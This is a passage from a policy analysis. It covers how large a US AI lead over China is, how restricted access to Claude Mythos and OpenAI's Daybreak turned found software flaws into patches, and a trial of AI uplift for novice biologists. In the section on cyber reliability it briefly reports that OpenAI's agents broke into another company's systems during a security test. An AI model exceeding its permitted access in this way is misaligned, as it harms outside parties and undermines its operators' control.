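Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. With *R* = 11, the lead is about 1.7 years if *g* is 4, and 1.0 year if *g* is 10. Both values of *g* match trends that Pilz, Heim and Brown report. The computation used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is a factor of 4 a year. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, which is a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives about 10.

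Those trends come from data that end in about 2022, and *g* may well be higher now that AI is doing some of the research. If *g* is 25, the same elevenfold advantage lasts nine months, and if it is 100, about six. The leader still has eleven times the follower's effective compute, which may be enough for a general who wants better drones than the enemy's. But faster progress makes a lead less useful to anyone whose defences take a fixed amount of time, such as a hospital that needs nine months to replace its old equipment.

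The formula can also test Anthropic's hope of a 12 to 24 month lead by 2028. If *g* is 10, a 12-month lead requires 10 times the follower's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 100 times. An elevenfold advantage gives 24 months only if China's effective compute grows no more than about 3.3-fold a year. Chip controls could help by both raising *R* and slowing the follower's growth. Even so, a 24-month lead looks ambitious unless AI progress in China is much slower than the older trends.

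### Chips and data centres

Estimates of China's own chip production suggest a much bigger American advantage than 11 to 1. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at 4 per cent of the American company Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, measured in total computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) gives a similar estimate, with Nvidia producing roughly 25 times as much as Huawei. It summarises a longer report from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, while Huawei's is equivalent to 880,000.

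Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

The size of single sites also matters, because developers need large numbers of connected chips to train a frontier model. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000),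 about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Two other Chinese sites are probably as large or slightly larger, but none that Epoch AI found comes close to Colossus 2.

Chinese laboratories also use foreign chips, so Huawei's output alone is not a measure of China's computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips, only about twice as much. According to the Council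 on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s, which are among Nvidia's better chips, in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

The formula turns these ratios into the following leads, in months.

| Comparison | Ratio | Lead if *g* = 4 | Lead if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing power in 2026, with US chip sales to China | 2 | 6 | 4 |
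| New computing power in 2026, with smuggling | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Total computing power, with tighter US controls | 11 | 21 | 12 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 23 | 14 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 | 28 | 17 |
| New computing power in 2026, without smuggling | 31 | 30 | 18 |

These figures are rough, since a year's production or a single site is only a proxy for a country's total. Even so, they show how much the lead depends on American policy. Selling chips freely would cut the lead from a year or more to a few months, while the choice between *g* = 4 and *g* = 10 changes it by less than half.

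### The gap between the models

Tests of the models themselves are less conclusive. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (9 October 2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), published two months later, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) tried to explain a much larger gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47.

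China appeared to fall behind in those two months because Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work on its own. That kind of ability also matters most for attack and defence, so a state newspaper's 3 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to the lead needed to protect a population.

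Index points do not measure a lead in months. Anthropic said in May that American models were "at least several months ahead". In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both figures are shorter than the 12 to 21 months the formula gives for an elevenfold advantage.

Part of the explanation is that 11 to 1 is a forecast of what tighter controls would achieve, and China could use smuggled and rented chips in the meantime. The formula also leaves out distillation and published research, which let a follower skip work that the leader had to pay for. Nor does all of a country's computing power go to training. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, while a Chinese laboratory can put a large share of a smaller total into one model. However, public tests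 could understate the lead because they leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 1 December 2026) separates what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. The distinction matters if the leader wants to slow down. A follower that depends mostly on copying would have less to copy and would slow down too, while a follower with strong capabilities of its own would keep advancing. So two rivals could both be nine months behind today, and one might have caught up a year later.

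### Does restricted access hold?

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. This works only if attackers don't already have something similar. Within two days of the April 2026 announcement, AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding software flaws, published a test suggesting that attackers might already have similar capabilities.

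In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE gave eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. All eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The models did less well on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One worked out the whole problem, another worked out most of it, and a third declared the code secure.

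AISLE gave the models a lot of help. It had already isolated the one faulty function from an enormous body of code, and it told the models how the FreeBSD function received data from the network. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a professional security tester, points out that the OpenBSD prompt also told the models to think about the behaviour that caused the flaw. Mythos, by contrast, started with a whole program and an instruction to find a vulnerability in it.

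Fort states that the test does not show that small models can find and exploit such flaws on their own. After a reader raised the problem of false alarms, AISLE gave six of the models the patched FreeBSD code. Only one recognised in all three attempts that the code was now safe, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that gives false alarms so often is little use for searching a large program unless something else can check its reports.

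Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test in which models got less help. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave three leading American models and two open Chinese ones the whole file containing each flaw and let them try eight times. None gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. When Semgrep showed them only the faulty function, two of the American models explained an important part of the FreeBSD flaw every time, and one of the Chinese models did so in six of eight attempts. Even then, no model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw more than once.

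Much of Mythos's advantage, then, seems to have been in finding the right place to look, but it was also better at using what it found. According to the same essay, Mythos turned 16 to 18 of the 41 known browser flaws in a test called ExploitBench into attacks that took full control, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with 1 or 2. AISLE had asked its models only to describe how an attack might work, not to build one. In a later article, AISLE's researchers found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models by first using software to narrow the search, but they did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

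Attackers sometimes get the kind of help that AISLE gave its models. When a developer publishes a fix, the change shows roughly where the flaw was, and a weak model may be able to work out the rest. Restricted access therefore gives most of its protection before the fix comes out. After that, anyone slow to install the fix may be exposed to attackers who never had access to Mythos.

Restricted access also has a time limit. The essay on Mythos quotes a prediction by the policy writer Dean Ball that other countries will have similar models "within a year or two". The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that controlled access, export controls on AI hardware and limits on distributing models may delay the spread of offensive capabilities, but are unlikely to last when technology spreads so fast around the world. It also predicts that AI will favour attackers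 in the near term and perhaps defenders later, which would make even a short delay valuable.

### Lengthening the lead or using it

A country can try to lengthen its lead or use the lead it has to prepare. These goals partly go together, since better security against theft and distillation lengthens a lead without taking anything from defenders at home. But chips, engineers and political attention are limited, and a developer that puts more of them into the next model has less left to help a water company secure its pumps with the current one.

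It also matters how a country lengthens its lead. Slowing its rivals down gives defenders more months before the rivals have the same capability, though the rivals may react badly. If the country speeds itself up instead, the gap in capability grows, but defenders get no extra time to protect places such as hospitals. The country also reaches the next dangerous capability sooner, so defenders have to start on a new problem before they have finished with the old one.

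Safety rules can use up surprisingly little of a lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the American safety laws then under discussion would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold advantage in computing power to 9.8-fold. By the formula above, that shortens the lead by three to five days. Selling enough chips to reduce the advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten it by 8 to 14 months. The estimate covers fairly light rules, mostly on testing and disclosure, and treats delay as a small extra cost. A developer that held back a finished model for three months of tests could use up three months of its lead. That might still be worthwhile, particularly if vetted defenders were working with the model during those months.

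The clearest sign that a country is wasting its lead is that the people who need the new capability don't have it. Suppose attackers will have a similar model in nine months. If banks get access in the first month and the suppliers of hospital software in the eighth, hospitals have a lead of only one month, even though the national lead is nine. Another bad sign is that the leader's advantage in computing power grows but the gap between its models and its rivals' doesn't, which suggests that rivals are copying or stealing its work.

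A country can also waste a lead by putting its AI to work too slowly. Anthropic warns that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models by deploying them faster. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a deliberate Chinese strategy, which some observers call "fast follow". The strategy accepts models one or two years behind the American ones, and Astral Codex Ten expects it to fail if the American models become superintelligent first.

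## Protection against cyberattack

From April 2026, a few dozen organisations had an AI model that could find serious software flaws better than almost any human expert, while most attackers probably had nothing as good. This was a small-scale version of the situation the protective claim describes. The companies involved published figures on what happened next, so computer security provides more evidence than any other field on the Conversion premise (that a lead becomes defences that reach people).

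### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Finding a software flaw protects people only after someone confirms that it is real, reports it to the software's maintainers, writes and tests a fix, releases it, and gets users to install it. AI can help at every step, but much of the work still has to wait for people.

| Step | How AI can help defenders | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search whole programs for flaws | Getting access to a good enough model and paying to run it |
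| Confirm | Reproduce the fault and show what an attacker could do with it | Weeding out false alarms and judging how serious the rest are |
| Report | Draft the report and remove duplicates | Getting the attention of overworked maintainers |
| Fix | Write and test a patch | Making sure that the patch breaks nothing else |
| Release | Run the final checks | Release schedules and coordination between suppliers |
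| Install | Find machines that still run the old version | Approvals, downtime and equipment too old to update |

Attackers have less to do than defenders. They find a flaw, sometimes by studying what a new fix repairs, then write code to exploit it and look for machines that still have it. They need nobody's approval, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm. An attack that fails nine times in ten can still be useful to a criminal, whereas a hospital can't install a patch that has a one in ten chance of stopping its scanners.

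Suppose an attacker and a defender each need 100 days to find the same software flaw. The attacker then needs 5 days to write an attack, while the defender needs 60 days to get a fix onto people's machines. If both start together, the attacker is ready on day 105 and the defender on day 160, so people are exposed for 55 days. Now suppose AI cuts the search to one day for both sides. The attacker is ready on day 6 and the defender on day 61, so people are still exposed for 55 days. But AI also finds many more flaws, and each one exposes people for another 55 days.

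If the defender gets the AI 55 days before the attacker, the gap disappears, which is the argument for restricting access. But a hospital that takes a year to install the fix would still be exposed for about ten months.

### What experts expected

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considers how each might change as AI improves.

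| Arguments for attackers | Arguments for defenders |
|---|---|
| They need only one success | Attackers have to get through every defence |
| They choose whom to strike | There are more defenders than attackers |
| They choose when to strike | Attacks take time |
| They choose their goals | Attacks risk escalation |
| Targets are easy to find | Defenders can watch their own networks |
| Defences have to be reliable | Defenders can recover |
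| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Attackers lack legitimacy |
| Defences have systematic weaknesses, which recur in many places | Defenders shape the digital terrain |
| Defences have systemic weaknesses, which let a failure spread | Defenders can draw on local resources |

The nine arguments on each side don't balance out, because AI affects some of them much more than others. Attacks take less time when AI does most of the work, so defenders lose some of the advantage they had from attacks being slow. Defenders gain more from being able to change their own systems if AI makes it cheap to rewrite old software. Better AI does little on its own to reduce bureaucracy.

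CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, summarises the result as "no single answer". Defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, because they can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. But AI would have to reliably do the work that now overwhelms defenders, and they would have to keep up as flaws are discovered faster. AI can also create new weak points. An AI system with access to everything in a company is an attractive target, and a company that has removed its manual controls may find it harder to keep operating during an attack.

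*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that AI could come to favour attackers, although it has mostly helped defenders so far. The report gives three reasons, the first of which is cost. The most capable models need a lot of computing power to run. Suppose a thorough search of one program for vulnerabilities costs $10,000. A company that relies on 500 programs needs $5 million to check them all, while an attacker can choose one and spend $10,000. This argument is weaker for software that many organisations share, because a single search can protect all of them, and stronger for a hospital's custom network, which nobody else is likely to check.

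CNAS's second reason is that AI may carry out whole attacks without human help. Many experts expected cyberattacks to be decisive in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but they played a fairly modest role. A sophisticated attack took months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so it was hard to time with a military operation. AI could remove that limit. The third reason is that AI is unreliable, which matters less to attackers who don't mind collateral damage. Defenders have to worry about what their own agents might do. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test.

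Lennart Maschmeyer is more hopeful about defence. In the Winter 2025/26 issue of *International Security*, he argues that AI is better at detecting than at deceiving, and intruders depend on deception to make hostile activity look normal. How much this helps probably depends on the attack. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years has to stay hidden throughout, but an extortion gang has to stay hidden only until it has locked the victim's files. If AI lets the gang do that within an hour, an alarm that nobody reads until the next morning comes too late to stop it.

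Three industry bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, share the National Academies' view that attackers will benefit first. According to CyberScoop, they think organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. So even experts who think defence could eventually win mostly say this depends on how quickly defenders can act on what AI finds.

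### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the largest early test of restricted access on 7 April. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. By then Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the line of code containing that flaw five million times without detecting it.

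The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. A bank used Mythos to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

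This has worked well for Firefox. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and, according to Anthropic, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

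The jump from 22 to 271 somewhat supports the Need premise, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The earlier search missed most of the flaws that a better model could find, so if Mozilla had stopped there, an attacker with a model like Mythos could have found many of them. But Firefox is close to a best case for Conversion because Mozilla controls the code, has staff who can repair it, and releases new versions often, and most copies of the browser update themselves.

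To reach more defenders, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so with access were therefore at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need it. But many of them maintain software that others use, so their repairs can protect far more people than their number suggests.

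A company also has to decide who can use its models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access, which include its newer models. Security teams can apply for these levels, but a hospital without a security team would find it hard to do so.

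OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which puts more emphasis on repairs. *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, argues that patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck. It cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year. Teams that small can't deal with most of the flaws if they receive a thousand new reports.

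In Patch the Planet, one part of the programme, OpenAI pays outside security experts to do most of the work before it reaches the maintainers. The experts ask the maintainers what they want, check the AI's findings, remove duplicates, and write and test the patches. The maintainers then decide whether to accept them. OpenAI also gives vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and lets security companies build its models into products for their customers. In August it expanded access through these products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026), which matters for firms that could never run such a model themselves.

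In September OpenAI offered $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*). The offer gives priority to defenders with few resources, including local governments, community banks, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers. Most of it is access to OpenAI's own products, so its value depends on whether these organisations have anyone to use them.

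### How many flaws became fixes

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity. Fewer than 6 per cent of the combined total had been patched.

Anthropic gave three explanations. Many reports were less than 90 days old, and finders usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. And Mythos was adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

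Later figures help to test the first explanation, but they can't be compared with the 14 per cent because they cover flaws of every severity. The November totals come from Anthropic's (2026) public record of its reports. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the matching totals for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
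|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

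The 90-day window can't explain all of this. All 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were past that limit by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to these flaws, about 60 per cent would still have had no known patch in November. Some of those were probably false alarms or flaws that maintainers had fixed quietly. As of May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its reports without checking them first, sometimes because maintainers asked for unchecked reports.

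A large backlog also built up before the reporting stage. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 of them real, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers through this process. Some of the others were already known or not worth fixing, but many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms had too few people to report them.

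Outsiders have questioned the figures. In September, Garrity (2026) compared two of Anthropic's records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. One record listed 421 patched flaws and the other 202. Anthropic had updated the second only twice, so it may simply have been out of date. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 per cent of them that way. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest, but people have also had to sort through more minor flaws to find the serious ones.

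Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It has published a coded fingerprint of each finding so that anyone can later check that it didn't change the details. But outsiders can't use the fingerprints today to tell whether the flaws are real or serious.

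OpenAI's figures look better. According to its *Daybreak* page, Patch the Planet had identified 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 patches, equal to 69 per cent of those produced and 24 per cent of the issues identified. The comparison is loose because the projects had volunteered and "issues" may not mean the same as Anthropic's "vulnerabilities". Still, a busy maintainer would probably rather receive a tested patch than another report of a problem. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, including with patching.

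Companies can fix flaws faster when they repair their own code, because they do not have to find a volunteer in another organisation and wait for a reply. Anthropic reported in May that its business customers had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

None of these figures measures how many people installed the patches, and a patch protects only those who do. If half of all users had installed each of the 75 patches that existed in May, an average user would have been safe from about 7 per cent of the 530 serious flaws. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw allowed an attacker to forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, and so to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The maintainers have fixed wolfSSL, but a router with the old version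 is safe only if its manufacturer issues an update and the owner installs it.

### Proofs that software can't fail in certain ways

Patching removes flaws one at a time, and nobody knows how many are left. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, to show that a program can never go wrong in a specified way. But it has been laborious. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

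Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by "fuzzing". A small test program feeds a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records any that make it crash. Claude turned such tests into proofs, and in some cases had to fix bugs first.

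EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show no input smaller than 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or the failure of a programmer's built-in check in any of 239 test programs. This is a far stronger guarantee than ordinary testing gives, because a proof covers every input below the limit. Five million test runs missed the flaw in FFmpeg because none of them used an input that triggered it.

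The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a simplified model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V chip, while most servers and phones use other kinds of chip. They cover only the parts of a library that the test program can reach, and they rule out only certain failures. Software can accept a forged certificate without crashing or misusing memory, so these proofs would not necessarily have caught the wolfSSL flaw. They also don't protect against attacks that deceive people, such as a caller who claims to be from the IT department and asks an employee for a password.

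jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a program that its developers had proved correct with Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. A tester used Claude to help attack the program. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors. The tester found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover.

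Proofs about software are especially useful for showing that AI can protect a population, because a computer can check them. A country doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, although someone still has to make sure that it proves the right thing. The verified software also has to replace the old software. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools and high costs as barriers, and notes that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. AI is reducing the cost, but a hospital may still keep an old machine because it works.

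### The attacks of autumn 2026

While defenders worked through their backlog, attackers were also adopting AI. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen this rise since September. Attackers were using software that security testers had designed to let AI agents probe networks, and running it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

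The NCSC found that these tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and cost little, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools were also "noisy", so they were easy to detect. That fits Maschmeyer's argument, although the NCSC warned that later versions may be stealthier.

This counts against the Need premise, at least for the attacks that most organisations now face. Organisations could stop nearly all of these attacks with measures such as changing exposed passwords, installing updates and asking for a second proof of identity at login. This is weaker evidence about a hostile state with a frontier model. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute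 had built, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours. A hospital that takes months to install updates may find it easier to connect fewer systems.

Defenders were making progress too. The head of the NCSC noted that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, in early November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. The NCSC still expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, has argued that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply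 defend agentically* (2026) also says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

Figures from Japan suggest a sharper rise. According to Nippon.com's "Double Trouble" (November 2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than 7 a day). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count alone does not show how many. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

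The most public emergency of the autumn involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, as The Next Web described in October. This was how AI-assisted defence should work, but word leaked before everyone could install the emergency fixes of 21 October, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws within hours. TechTarget's "PHP2Shell postmortem" (December 2026) recounts how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

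By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The defenders' head start had shrunk from weeks to almost nothing, but large organisations reacted quickly, which may partly explain why the damage was not worse. They used a simple precaution that needed no AI. But someone who runs a small shop's website in the evenings may not have heard about the flaws until the next day.

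### Who remains exposed

Better tools for defenders do little for people whose equipment nobody can update. A hospital may keep a scanner for fifteen years, long after the supplier of its operating system has stopped issuing fixes. AI makes such machines more dangerous to keep, because attackers can use it to search for flaws in old software as easily as in new software. Disconnecting the machines from the internet or keeping them on a separate network helps, but both take staff time and money. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit.

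Small firms can't afford large security teams or the most talented specialists, as Lohn points out, so their security depends a lot on who runs their systems. A large cloud company can repair the software for every customer at once, while a dentist who keeps records on a server in the back room has to install the fix or pay somebody to do it. But one successful attack on the cloud company could reach every dentist who uses it.

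Poorer countries have so far had little part in the restricted-access programmes. The partnerships that OpenAI announced in June were with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions of the European Union. People elsewhere still benefit from repairs to shared software. A clinic in Malawi that uses Firefox gets the same 271 fixes as a bank in New York, if its computers can run the new version. But it gets no help with software that Malawi's health ministry commissioned, or with phones that no longer receive updates.

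### How to tell whether defence is winning

The number of flaws that defenders find is a poor measure of safety, because it goes up both when they search harder and when programmers write worse code. The number of flaws left would be more useful, and two separate searches can give a rough estimate of it.

Suppose one model finds 200 flaws in a program and another finds 100. If the first model also found 80 of those 100, it probably caught about 80 per cent of all the flaws, so the total is about 250. The two models have found 220 between them, leaving about 30. If they have only 20 in common, the total is about 1,000, and about 720 are left. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate for flaws tends to be too low, because a flaw that is easy for one model to find is often easy for another, and neither search counts flaws that only a better model could recognise.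 But if each new model found few serious flaws that older ones had missed, defenders could be fairly confident that serious flaws were running out.

How quickly organisations install fixes matters as much. One measure is the share of machines that still lack an available fix on the day attackers first exploit the flaw. Organisations could measure this by scanning their own networks. If the share fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent over a few years, AI would be helping defenders to install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws, which they now tend to do too late.

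Governments should also count the harm, including successful break-ins, money lost and days when a hospital could not treat patients normally. A rise in attempted attacks would be much less worrying if the number that succeeded were falling. They should keep separate figures for hospitals, small firms and poorer countries, because attackers who can no longer get into a bank may turn to these targets instead.

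## Protection against biological attack

Amodei worries more about biology than about any other kind of misuse, partly because a pathogen keeps spreading while defenders organise their response. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify its cause, make enough of a vaccine or treatment, and get it to people who may live hours from a clinic or may not want it. Health services have no equivalent to a software update, which a browser's developers can write overnight and send to most users within days. A country could have much better AI than any attacker and still lose many people, which makes biology the hardest test of the Conversion premise.

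### What thirty days are worth

If infections double every three days, they grow about 1,000-fold in 30 days (2^10 = 1,024), so health workers who respond 30 days sooner face about one-thousandth as many infections. If 1,000 people have caught the disease and each has 20 contacts, health workers need to reach 20,000 people. A month later, they would need to reach about 20 million.

With a slower disease, an early start is worth less.

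| Infections double every | Response starts 10 days sooner | Response starts 30 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 times fewer infections | 1,024 times fewer |
| 6 days | 3 times fewer | 32 times fewer |
| 12 days | 1.8 times fewer | 6 times fewer |

The example assumes steady growth, which means that people don't start avoiding one another and that too few are immune to slow the disease. It also counts only the infections at the moment the response begins. If the response makes the outbreak shrink, the number of later infections falls by about the same factor. If the response is too weak to shrink it, many of the same people may still catch the disease later.

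The 30 days can come from a better sensor, a quicker laboratory or a health minister who decides sooner. AI can help a lot with the first two.

### How much AI helps a would-be attacker

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. These tests did not show whether a beginner could use such advice successfully in a laboratory.

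*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and frontier models without safety classifiers, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

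So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

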